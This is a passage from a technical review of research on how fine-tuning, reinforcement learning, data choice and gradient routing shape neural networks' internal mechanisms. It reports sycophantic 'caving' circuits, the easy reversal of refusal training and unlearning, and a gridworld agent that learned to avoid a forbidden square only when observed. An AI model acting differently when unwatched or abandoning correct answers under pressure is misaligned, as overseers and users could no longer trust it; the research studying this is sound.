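*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey of the field, took up this view, concluding from several studies that existing fine-tuning methods mainly make shallow edits to a model's representations and circuits, so training a model to refuse harmful requests may be easy to undo. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) objects that earlier circuit studies may not apply where a model starts out poor at a task and fine-tuning improves it. Jain and colleagues' experiments partly answer this objection. Their networks had barely practised counting b, though a network that can count one letter already has most of what it needs to count another.

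Later studies of larger models mostly fit the wrapper account. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared fine-tuned models in the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 families and found that fine-tuning for different purposes largely reused the same channels for a given ability. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights dropped from 64.8% to 38.9% on questions about a subject it was meant to forget, and 25 more training steps brought it back to 61.0%.

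The most detailed study, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), follows one mechanism through several stages of training. It examines why language models "cave", or abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B." Many researchers attribute caving to post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained base model into an assistant. Post-training often begins with fine-tuning on example conversations, continues with training on preferences between answers, and ends with reinforcement learning.

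In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, researchers found eight attention heads that together accounted for most caving to hints on multiple-choice questions. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from the same prompt without the hint restored the correct answer in 69% to 92% of the cases where the hint had changed it. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%.

The mechanism seems to predate post-training. Most base models already caved to hints when given the questions as plain text. In the chat format, they seldom answered correctly even without a hint, so they had few correct answers to abandon, which made caving look like a product of post-training. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a hint, raised its caving in the chat format to the level of a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. The same eight heads accounted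 for 54% to 73% of the answers that changed.

Reinforcement learning then made the hints more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, Gupta, Zhang and Jin ran models from before and after this stage with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers. All other computations used each model's own weights. For hints such as "I think the answer is B", this moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour. In one of the two model families, swapping randomly chosen layers sometimes worked as well, but only when they included a layer with an important head from the circuit. Random sets that avoided the relevant layers moved the behaviour by less than 30%.

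Post-training thus appears to change when and how strongly the model uses an existing circuit, but the evidence has gaps. When the researchers copied the base model's query and output weights for the heads into the finished assistant, its caving hardly changed. This indicates that those weights don't explain the difference between the two models, but the copied heads still received input from layers that post-training had altered. The circuit experiments also covered only models with up to 14 billion weights, and the heads had only a modest role when models answered in their own words.

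### Can reinforcement learning build something new?

The evidence conflicts most for reinforcement learning. One view is that it only changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this view. Developers usually penalize the model for straying too far from the original, so training can be understood as redistributing probability among answers the original model could already give.

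The standard formula for this penalty makes the claim precise. If an answer y has probability p(y) in the original model and earns reward r(y), the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

p(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. An answer with zero probability stays at zero. But "redistribution" can be drastic. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward of 1, all other answers have a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The factor exp(10) is about 22,000, so the probability of the correct answer rises to about 69%. A behaviour that nobody would have seen in a thousand attempts becomes the usual one. The formula doesn't specify what internal changes produce this result.

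Two studies support the view that fine-tuning leaves existing mechanisms largely in place. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights that learned noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning. Training neither added nor removed information about the seven concepts tested, but it changed which features dominated in the middle of the network. The models could have learned other concepts that the study did not test. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems mostly selected and refined patterns of reasoning from pretraining, and that the effect depended on the data used in both stages.

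In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue that this view is incomplete. They pretrained a transformer to rewrite strings one rule at a time. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to the correct single symbol, whatever steps it took. Some problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256-token limit.

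The model learned to combine rules. For example, it replaced "bae" directly with "a", merging the two rules above into one step. Such shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single-rule steps by about round 12,500. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts.

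Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one logic gate at a time. At four levels of difficulty where this method took too many steps, reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any, even in 1,024 attempts. Every successful solution used at least one valid shortcut. The trained model also used a simplification that it had never been shown or needed in training, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

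The shortcuts still depended on the pretraining data. If the pretraining examples seldom contained several reductions in a row, the shortcuts never became common, even when the total number of reductions was the same as in a run where the shortcuts did become common. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning builds procedures from components learned in pretraining.

Whether this counts as a new mechanism depends on the level of description. The complete procedure was practically absent beforehand, although its parts were already present. Abdulsalam and colleagues studied the steps the models wrote down, not the circuits that produced them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin did intervene inside the models, but they studied a much simpler behaviour. A model that has learned to merge steps may also still be able to take them one at a time, so the new procedure may not have replaced the old one.

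### What happens if fine-tuning goes on for longer

Most of these experiments stop soon after the new behaviour appears. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) continued fine-tuning past that point in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* and found that the old mechanism slowly disappeared.

Researchers pretrained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar with four levels of rules. At every level, each symbol had several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. The fine-tuning data included only some of them, for instance three out of six. If a model had merely stopped producing the missing expansions, it should still be able to use them as context when they appeared earlier in a sequence. The researchers therefore measured how often the model produced the missing expansions, how well it predicted what came after them, and whether its activations still represented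 them as equivalent to the remaining ones.

Production of the missing expansions fell from about half to almost zero early on. It fell first for the lowest level of rules and last for the highest. By the researchers' formula, the highest level takes about five times as long as the lowest when three expansions remain. The activations hardly changed during this period, and the model still used the missing expansions to predict the next symbol. Both abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

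The two stages depend differently on the learning rate η. Each update in these experiments moves the weights by roughly η. If the updates all point the same way, n of them cover a distance of about ηn, but if they point in random directions, they cover only about η√n. Moving the weights a distance D therefore takes

D/η steps with a consistent push, and (D/η)² steps with random noise.

Luo and colleagues found that the time needed to suppress the behaviour was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time needed to erode the representations was proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore makes suppression take ten times as long and erosion a hundred times as long. They infer that the error signal drives suppression, while erosion is a slow drift caused by noise in the updates. A model pretrained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on one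 of them showed a similar gap between suppression and erosion.

This partly reconciles the results on wrappers with those on erasure. Jain and colleagues used small learning rates, which would have kept their networks in the first stage, where an old skill is suppressed but intact. A large learning rate shortens both stages, the second much more than the first. Weight decay also made the erosion happen sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it. Developers who add such a penalty to preserve a model's useful abilities may therefore also preserve the ones they meant to remove.

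## Can the choice of training data select the mechanism?

The choice of training data can select a network's mechanism, even when every training example fits all the candidate rules. Wang and Murfet added training strings that both Equal-Count and Nested reject, and this changed which parenthesis rule small transformers learned. They found these strings by estimating each training example's effect on how freely the weights can vary around a solution.

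### Measuring the freedom around a solution

Suppose a network has a single weight w between −1 and 1, and its loss is zero at w = 0 and positive everywhere else. If the loss is w², it is at or below a small tolerance ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4).

| Tolerance ε | Length for w² | Length for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
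| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the first interval shrinks by a factor of 10 and the second by only about 3.2. With many weights, the length becomes a volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the local learning coefficient λ by how this volume shrinks near a solution:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ as ε approaches zero,

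where c is a constant. Some losses add a factor that depends on the logarithm of ε. The coefficient is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is also the number of extra bits of information needed to specify weights with half the error.

The losses w² and 100w² both have a coefficient of 1/2. The second is much steeper, but that difference affects only c, so a gentler slope does not by itself mean a lower coefficient. A quadratic bowl in d dimensions has a coefficient of d/2. Neural networks usually have lower coefficients than this because many changes to their weights don't change their outputs.

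In the two-feature model without conflicting examples, the low-loss region is a strip along the line a + b = 1. Its width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 at every point on the line and does not favor either feature. If some examples conflict, only a = 1, b = 0 has zero loss. The region around that point is an ellipse with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. Even one conflicting example in a million raises λ to 1, but the ellipse is then so long that it looks like a strip unless ε is extremely small.

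Nobody can calculate such volumes directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead run gradient descent with added noise and a pull back toward the solution, so that the weights wander nearby. They then estimate

λ ≈ (n / log n) · (average loss nearby − loss at the solution),

where n is the number of training examples. If wandering barely raises the loss, the coefficient is low. Because n is finite, these estimates change gradually with the data, even where the exact coefficient would jump.

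### Why a Bayesian learner prefers the lower coefficient

A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to all settings of the weights instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior, which is the probability of each setting before it has any data, and multiplies this by the probability that setting gives to the training examples. For n examples with average loss L, the second probability is exp(−nL).

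Weights whose loss is above the minimum by much more than 1/n therefore end up with almost no probability. Most of what remains lies within about 1/n of the minimum, and the volume of that region is roughly n^(−λ). The total probability around a solution is then proportional to exp(−nL) · n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Sumio Watanabe proved a precise version of this formula, which is the central result of singular learning theory. For two solutions A and B, it implies

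log(odds of A over B) ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n.

If the losses are equal, the first term vanishes and the solution with the lower coefficient is more likely. With the 200,000 training strings in Li and colleagues' parenthesis experiment, a coefficient lower by 1/4 multiplies a solution's odds by about 21, and one lower by 1 multiplies them by 200,000.

If the losses differ, the first term eventually dominates, because n grows much faster than log n. With limited data, however, a solution with a slightly higher loss can still be favored if its coefficient is low enough. Wang and Murfet suggest that this could be why, when the cheese is often but not always in the corner, an agent rewarded for finding cheese learns to go to the corner.

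Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that the theory does not determine whether the preferred solution, the one with the lowest coefficient, implements the intended behaviour or a shortcut that matches it only on the training data.

### Does gradient descent have the same preference?

Developers train networks by gradient descent, so Wang and Murfet have to assume that gradient descent tends to find the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. They call this a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and Levine calls it a central open question.

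Some experiments support this. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) estimated how often gradient descent finds each function that fits the training data. These frequencies correlated closely with the Bayesian probabilities, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches gave image networks lower coefficients and better test accuracy, even when most of the training losses were almost zero.

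Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, proposes a possible explanation for the preference. If the loss is w₁⁴w₂², it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the solutions form two crossing lines. Moving off the line w₂ = 0 raises the loss in proportion to w₂², which gives a coefficient of 1/2. Moving off the line w₁ = 0 raises it in proportion to w₁⁴, which gives 1/4. Larsson's analysis suggests that, under gradient descent with random noise, weights that start on the line w₂ = 0 drift along it to the crossing, move onto the line w₁ = 0 and stay there.

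Larsson does not prove that training converges to this behaviour, and the analysis assumes very small updates, noise of equal strength in every direction, and a smoother loss than ReLU units produce. Without noise, the analogy can fail completely. *Phase Transitions in Attention*, also from 2026, notes that noiseless training can get stuck in a local minimum, which cannot happen to the Bayesian posterior.

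### From a desired internal change to a change in the data

Changing the training data changes the loss, and with it the coefficients of the solutions. Wang and Murfet use this in a method they call patterning, which starts with a desired internal structure and works out which training data should produce it. This is the reverse of interpretability research, which looks for the internal structure of a network that is already trained.

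The method relies on susceptibilities. A susceptibility is the rate at which some internal quantity changes as one training example receives slightly more weight. Estimating it doesn't require retraining the network. Researchers let the weights wander around the solution, as they do to estimate λ, and record the internal quantity φ, the loss on the example ℓ, and the average loss L. The susceptibility is

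χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two numbers tend to rise and fall together. If the example's loss is unusually high whenever φ is high, giving the example more weight makes those settings less probable, so φ falls and χ is negative. When φ measures how much the loss rises near a solution, χ acts as a "rate of change" of the local learning coefficient, as *Structural Inference* (2025) puts it.

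With several internal quantities and many examples, the susceptibilities form a table χ. A small change Δh in the examples' weights then changes the internal quantities by about

Δμ = χ Δh.

To go in the other direction, one chooses the desired Δμ and calculates

Δh = χ⁺ Δμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. It gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired internal change, provided that some change in the data can produce it at all.

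Suppose someone wants networks to learn Nested, so they try to lower its coefficient by 1 and raise Equal-Count's by 1. The table lists made-up susceptibilities for three strings.

| | String 1 | String 2 | String 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility of Nested's coefficient | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Susceptibility of Equal-Count's coefficient | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Calculated change in weight | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

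The solution moves weight from the first string to the second. It doesn't change the weight of the third because that string affects both rules equally. In this example, the change in weight is proportional to Equal-Count's susceptibility minus Nested's. Wang and Murfet call this difference the susceptibility gap and used it instead of the full calculation to choose strings.

### Speeding up or suppressing an induction circuit

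Wang and Murfet first tested patterning on a two-layer language model with 3 million weights and eight attention heads per layer. Such models normally form an induction head, a two-layer circuit that continues a repeated sequence.

Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of all sixteen heads for each token in a large sample of text. They split the resulting table into patterns, each pairing a group of tokens with the heads that respond to them. Earlier work had found that the second strongest pattern linked repeated sequences to the induction circuit. They therefore multiplied the loss on the tokens most typical of that pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models with each setting.

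With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier than usual and matched repeated sequences more strongly. Models with the ordinary weighting typically had one induction head and sometimes two, whereas those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

This result is not very surprising. An induction head is useful only for predicting repeated sequences, so training does little to favor one when errors on those sequences carry no penalty. A simple search for repeated pairs of tokens might have picked out many of the same tokens. The experiment is therefore better evidence that susceptibilities can identify the data behind a known circuit than that they are needed to control that circuit.

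The method also required about 7.7 billion forward passes (single runs of the model on one example) to measure enough susceptibilities, roughly 500 times the computation used to train the model. The weighting also affected more than the intended circuit. When the multiplier was 0, the heads' responses to numbers and word endings changed somewhat.

### Adding strings that both rules reject

The parenthesis experiment is a harder test because its goal is to select between two rules that fit the data equally well. Wang and Murfet took 30 of Li and colleagues' trained networks and chose the three that rejected the most separating strings to represent Nested and the three that rejected the fewest to represent Equal-Count. They then measured how 1,024 ordinary training strings affected each group's coefficient.

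The strings with the largest gaps included two recognisable kinds:

- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(())))".
- "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other. Their running balance also spends at least as much time below zero as above it, as in ")())".

The Equal-Count and Nested rules both label "almost nested" and "almost equal" strings False, because neither kind has equal counts. Adding these strings to the training data therefore gives a network no direct evidence about which rule is right. The susceptibilities nevertheless predicted that adding "almost nested" strings would favour Equal-Count and adding "almost equal" strings would favour Nested.

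The researchers generated more strings of each kind and put several copies of them into the training data in place of randomly chosen False strings. They trained 100 new networks on each version of the data, using ten sets of starting weights and ten orderings of the examples.

| Training data | Added strings, including copies | Their share of all False strings | Average rejection rate on separating strings |
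|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | – | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | 36,600 | 37% | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | 76,000 | 70% | 0.497 |

A rate of 0 means Equal-Count and a rate of 1 means Nested. With the original data, most networks learned Equal-Count but some learned Nested. With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" strings moved the average toward Nested, but the networks still accepted about half of the separating strings.

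Wang and Murfet attribute the weaker second effect to "almost equal" strings already being more common, so that adding more of them should make less difference. Of 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 are "almost equal" and only about 500 are "almost nested".

The original data evidently did not fix the choice between the two rules very firmly, since adding False strings could change it. But this method was much better at producing one rule than the other. If the developers had wanted Nested, the proper test for matched parentheses, the added strings would have helped but would not have produced it reliably.

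### Why the "almost equal" strings worked

Wang and Murfet also checked whether the coefficients had changed as predicted. They took 15 of the original networks and estimated each one's coefficient on all three versions of the data, without retraining.

| Added strings | Intended change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost nested" | higher for Nested | much higher for Nested, hardly any change for Equal-Count |
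| "Almost equal" | higher for Equal-Count | lower for both, and much lower for Nested |

The first row is a clear success. In the second, the researchers meant to make Equal-Count harder, which would have raised its coefficient, but the coefficient fell. Nested became more competitive only because it got easier and its own coefficient fell further.

They suggest that the linear approximation may have broken down. A susceptibility is a slope measured at the original data, so it predicts only the effect of small changes. Suppose that raising the share of some kind of string by h changes a coefficient by h − 2h². The slope at h = 0 is 1, and h = 0.01 raises the coefficient by nearly 0.01, but h = 0.7 lowers it by 0.28. Increasing "almost equal" strings from a few percent of the False examples to 70% is a large change.

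The way they selected the strings could also be responsible. A string can have a large gap in favour of Nested because it raises Equal-Count's coefficient or because it mainly lowers Nested's, and ranking strings by the gap doesn't separate these cases. Adding the strings in several smaller amounts would help decide between the explanations, because a failure of the linear approximation should disappear as the amounts shrink.

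The hand-built counting network offers a more concrete idea of why these strings matter. Equal-Count needs only that network's check on the final balance, while Nested also needs its error signals. For two strings of 40 symbols, the values are:

| String | Size of final balance ÷ 40 | Average error signal |
|---|---|---|
| 38 correctly nested symbols, then "))" | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| "))", then "()" nineteen times | 0.05 | 0.15 |

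The first string is "almost nested". Its prefixes go wrong only at the end, so the error signal is tiny and counting is a much easier way to reject the string. The second is "almost equal", and its error signal is three times as strong as the count. Training on many strings of the second kind could therefore reward a network for learning to check prefixes, even though counting would also give the right answer. This is only a possible explanation, because trained networks may not work like the hand-built one, but it fits the finding that "almost equal" strings made Nested easier.

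If slopes measured at the start are reliable only for small changes, one remedy is to make many small changes and remeasure the slopes after each one. Wang and Murfet plan to adjust the data this way throughout training, but their published experiments all change the data once, before training starts.

### Diverse data and symbolic mechanisms

Less targeted changes to the data can also determine which mechanism a network learns. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small to continue two patterns of arbitrary tokens, ABA and ABB. For example, "fox cup fox, sun pen" should be followed by "sun", and "fox cup cup, sun pen" by "pen".

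A network can solve this task symbolically by checking whether the third token repeats the first or the second, whatever the tokens are. In some of the trained networks, attention heads did this by marking the third token as role A or role B, and later layers then picked the token with the same role in the second group. If particular tokens always play the same role in training, the network can instead memorise each token's role.

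Li and Webb used a steering vector to distinguish these mechanisms. They averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, then replaced one average with the other while the network processed a new prompt. If the network represents the role separately from the token, this swap should make it continue the other pattern. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network switched patterns.

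| What the researchers varied | Flip rate with less diverse data | Flip rate with more diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | about 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Number of different tokens | 0% with 50 | close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% when all were | 98% when none were |

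The first row provides little evidence about the choice between mechanisms, because networks trained on few prompts also failed on new ones. In the last row, all the networks were accurate on new prompts like those in training, but they differed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, so that tokens that had always been A became B. With 100 different tokens, networks trained entirely on role-bound tokens failed this test.

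With a much larger vocabulary, networks passed the reversed test even when every token had kept one role throughout training, so that no training prompt penalised relying on those roles. A likely reason is that memorising the roles of thousands of tokens takes many precisely set weights, whereas comparing positions takes the same few regardless of vocabulary size. In terms of singular learning theory, a larger vocabulary should raise the learning coefficient of memorising more than that of comparing, though Li and Webb didn't measure this.

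The effect of the data also depended on how long the networks trained. With only 50 tokens, a 12-layer network reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still zero. The symbolic mechanism appeared only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A much smaller two-layer network had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate, perhaps because it was too small to use the statistical shortcut.

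The kind of network mattered less than it had for the parenthesis rules. A network without attention took about twice as long as a transformer to learn the task, but it also reached a flip rate of 100%. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. Their experiments support this for small networks trained on one simple kind of task, and a second task partly confirmed it. The networks reproduced only some of the machinery that earlier work had found in large language models, which have far more varied training data.

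### Adding examples on which the rules disagree

An alternative is to add training examples that only one of the rules gets right. For parentheses, this means adding strings on which the rules disagree and labelling them False. In the two-feature model, even a small share of conflicting examples left only one solution with zero loss.

The free-energy formula shows how much stronger this pressure can be. Suppose 200 of 200,000 training strings are separating strings, and an Equal-Count network gives the correct answer a probability of 1% on each. Each of these strings adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to nL, which is therefore about 920 higher for Equal-Count than for Nested. Since log 200,000 is about 12.2, Equal-Count's λ would have to be about 75 lower than Nested's to make up for this. Patterning that adds only strings on which the rules agree leaves nL equal for the two networks and works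 entirely through the smaller term, λ log n.

Gradient descent may not respond as decisively as the formula implies. It can be slow to correct a rule when few examples conflict with it, and a large network might memorise 200 exceptions instead of learning the prefix check. Levine lists a version of this as an open problem. An agent learns to collect a coin that is at the right-hand end of the level in all but a small share of the training levels. Nobody can yet calculate how likely the trained network is to keep going right when the coin is elsewhere, even for a network with only two hidden units.

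Adding such examples also requires someone to know that the two rules differ and to find inputs on which they give different results. Performance on ordinary inputs doesn't reveal that these examples are needed. In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), every training method earned a high reward where the two goals agreed, but some of the methods produced agents that headed for the corner when the goals conflicted.

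The strings that patterning adds fit both rules, but Wang and Murfet still used the separating strings to decide which of the original networks represented Nested and which represented Equal-Count. Anyone who can do that could usually add the same strings, correctly labelled, directly to the training data. Patterning would have a clearer advantage if researchers could identify the two groups from the networks' internals instead, for example by the attention heads that predicted Nested on familiar strings.

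The method could also help where a bias is easy to detect but hard to counter with individual examples. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies it to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and can learn to favour superficial features such as length. The method computes a susceptibility for every pair of answers in the training data and uses it to set the pair's weight when the reward model is retrained. Increasing the variety of the data, as Li and Webb did, requires even less knowledge of the competing rules but gives developers no direct way to specify which one the network should learn.

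## Can interventions during training select the mechanism?

Some interventions during training can select the mechanism, while others mostly change when it acts. Researchers have restricted which weights an example can update, and have trained chosen activations to play a specific role. Both methods changed the network's internal organisation in ways that tests could confirm. Two other methods induce an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, with a steering vector or a prompt, so that training needs to change the weights less to produce it. The trait is usually weaker afterwards, but with the prompting method it often returns when a later prompt resembles the one used in training.

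### Restricting which weights learn from which data

In the two-feature model, ordinary training from a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 produces a model that follows x₂. If the trainer blocks all updates to b, a must rise to 0.7 to bring the sum of the weights to 1, and the model follows x₁. The examples and the final loss are the same in both cases. To intervene this way, the trainer only has to know that a is the weight on x₁.

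In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which weights will come to serve which feature. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, approached the problem from the other side. They chose a region of the network and let certain data train only that region. To do this, they replaced an activation h with

m·h + (1 − m)·stop(h),

where stop(h) has the same value as h but passes no gradient back. The two terms always add up to h, so the network's output doesn't change. The gradient, however, is multiplied by m, which depends on the example. With m = 1 the example trains the weights behind h as usual, and with m = 0 it can't reach them through h.

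Cloud and colleagues' simplest test used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. Images of the digits 0 to 4 trained only the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 trained only the other 16. The team then trained a separate decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the second half alone. It rebuilt 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. This split is hard to achieve because an encoding trained on only one of the two sets normally contains enough information to rebuild the other set too.

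Developers can use the same method to collect an unwanted ability in one part of a language model and delete it after training. The researchers trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and routed stories that mentioned forests or trees, a fifth of the data, to extra neurons. They then deleted those neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

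Leaving the forest stories out of training, the obvious alternative to gradient routing, was the most robust method against retraining when all of those stories were labeled. When only some were labeled, gradient routing removed more of the ability. It also raised the loss on the other stories, and the increase was larger when more data was routed.

### Why a few labels can be enough

Gradient routing works with incomplete labels because the network tends to use the same region for related unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the labelled examples have built useful features in the region, those features also reduce the error on similar unlabelled examples, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

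In one experiment, researchers restricted the training signal from the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream across several layers. That dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. This effect, called absorption, did not occur in a comparison method that ran labelled forest stories and all other stories through separate modules. The module for labelled forest stories never processed unlabelled forest stories, so it couldn't reduce the error on them.

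The results were less clear in a larger test. In a model with 700 million weights, the researchers routed 20 words connected with virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone was not selective. Virology suffered more than web text only after 32 steps of repair on web text and some retraining on two virology documents. The loss was then 0.18 above its original value on virology and 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 words from the calculation hardly changed the virology figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

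The experiment closest to the choice between two rules used reinforcement learning. An agent moved around a small grid where it was supposed to reach a "diamond" square and avoid a "ghost" square. In most episodes, the trainers could not tell which of the two it had reached, but the agent could see whether a square was under observation. Ordinary training rewarded the agent for reaching either square unless the trainers saw it reach the ghost. The agent learned to avoid observed ghosts and go to nearby unobserved ones.

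With gradient routing, the network had one module for each kind of square. Observed episodes updated only the module for the square the agent had reached, and unobserved episodes updated the network as usual. The researchers then made the agent rely on the diamond module. With 5% of squares under observation, the agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much observation. Here gradient routing produced a rule that the reward didn't specify. The task was very simple, though, and the method depends on the agent still behaving sensibly with one module switched off.

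### Later versions of gradient routing

Two later studies refined the method, and the second also tested it on much larger models. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) blocked updates to the weights instead of blocking the gradients passing through activations. Blocking gradients at an activation also changes the gradients for earlier layers and still lets some unwanted updates through. They also switched off the special region while the network trained on data known to be harmless, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.

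Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using a training method to remove its knowledge of biology. Training took 6% more computation to reach the same performance on other subjects. To test whether the knowledge was really gone, they fine-tuned the model on biology until it did as well on the subject as a model that had never lost that knowledge.

| Method of removing biology | Training tokens needed to recover it |
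|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Gradient routing, then deletion | 92 million |

By this measure, deleting the region was as thorough as never training on the subject. The unlearning method fine-tunes a finished model to disrupt its representations of biology. Its quick reversal resembles what Jain and colleagues found with wrappers.

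Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a network several removable modules so that a developer could offer different users different abilities from one model. They scored performance by how far into training an ordinary model reaches the same loss. On children's stories with four removable topics, the modular network scored 0.95 on topics whose module stayed in and 0.94 on the remaining stories. Separate models trained without the unwanted data scored 0.96 on both.

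Removing a module left performance on its topic well above zero. In one case the score after removal was 0.61, while a model that had never trained on the topic scored 0.65. A model can learn much of what it needs for one kind of story from other kinds, so deletion can remove only what is specific to a topic.

Roland and colleagues also trained models with up to 5 billion weights and removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. The modular models continued to perform much like models trained on filtered data as size increased. The researchers' recovery test was mild, using only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and they expect that someone with far more data could recover part of what they removed.

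### Training an activation to play a chosen role

Gradient routing determines where a network learns something, but not how the computation works. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which specifies part of the computation by turning the test for causal abstraction into a training objective.

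The developer first has to write down an algorithm with named intermediate values and decide which activations should stand for each one. Training then repeatedly takes a base input and a source input, copies the activations for one value from the source into the base, and adds the loss

Loss(algorithm's answer after the swap, network's answer after the swap).

If this loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network.

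Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network answers True when both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and it answers True if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. All four possible inputs give the right answer. The intended algorithm stores x₁ in the first unit and x₂ in the second, but each unit also takes in a little of the other input, and the network needs that extra amount.

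Swapping hidden values between inputs can make the network answer incorrectly. The input (1, 0) gives h₁ = 0.45, and (0, 1) gives h₂ = 0.5. Together, these two values should indicate that both inputs are 1, but they add up to only 0.95, so the network answers False. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way. After one training update on a failed swap, which mainly increases the two large weights, every swap gives the right answer. The update changes the mechanism without changing the network's answers to its four ordinary inputs.

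### When the training data leave out a combination

The main experiment tested whether this kind of training could also change the rule. Each image contained four handwritten digits in a grid. The digit at the top left determined which of the other three was the answer. Geiger and colleagues used training images in which certain digits never appeared in certain places. For example, a 1, 2 or 3 never appeared at the top right. The test images contained the missing combinations.

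| Training method | Accuracy on training images (%) | Accuracy on test images (%) | Correct after swaps, test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Extra task: name the digit in each place | 99.6 | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Extra images with digits moved around | 99.4 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Interchange interventions | 99.6 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| Interchange interventions, same place only | 99.4 | 0.1 | 16.9 |
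| Interchange interventions and extra task | 99.6 | 96.0 | 96.6 |

The ordinary network failed completely on the test images. Nothing in its training had contradicted a rule such as "the answer from the top right is never 1". Interchange interventions fixed the failure without reducing performance on the training images.

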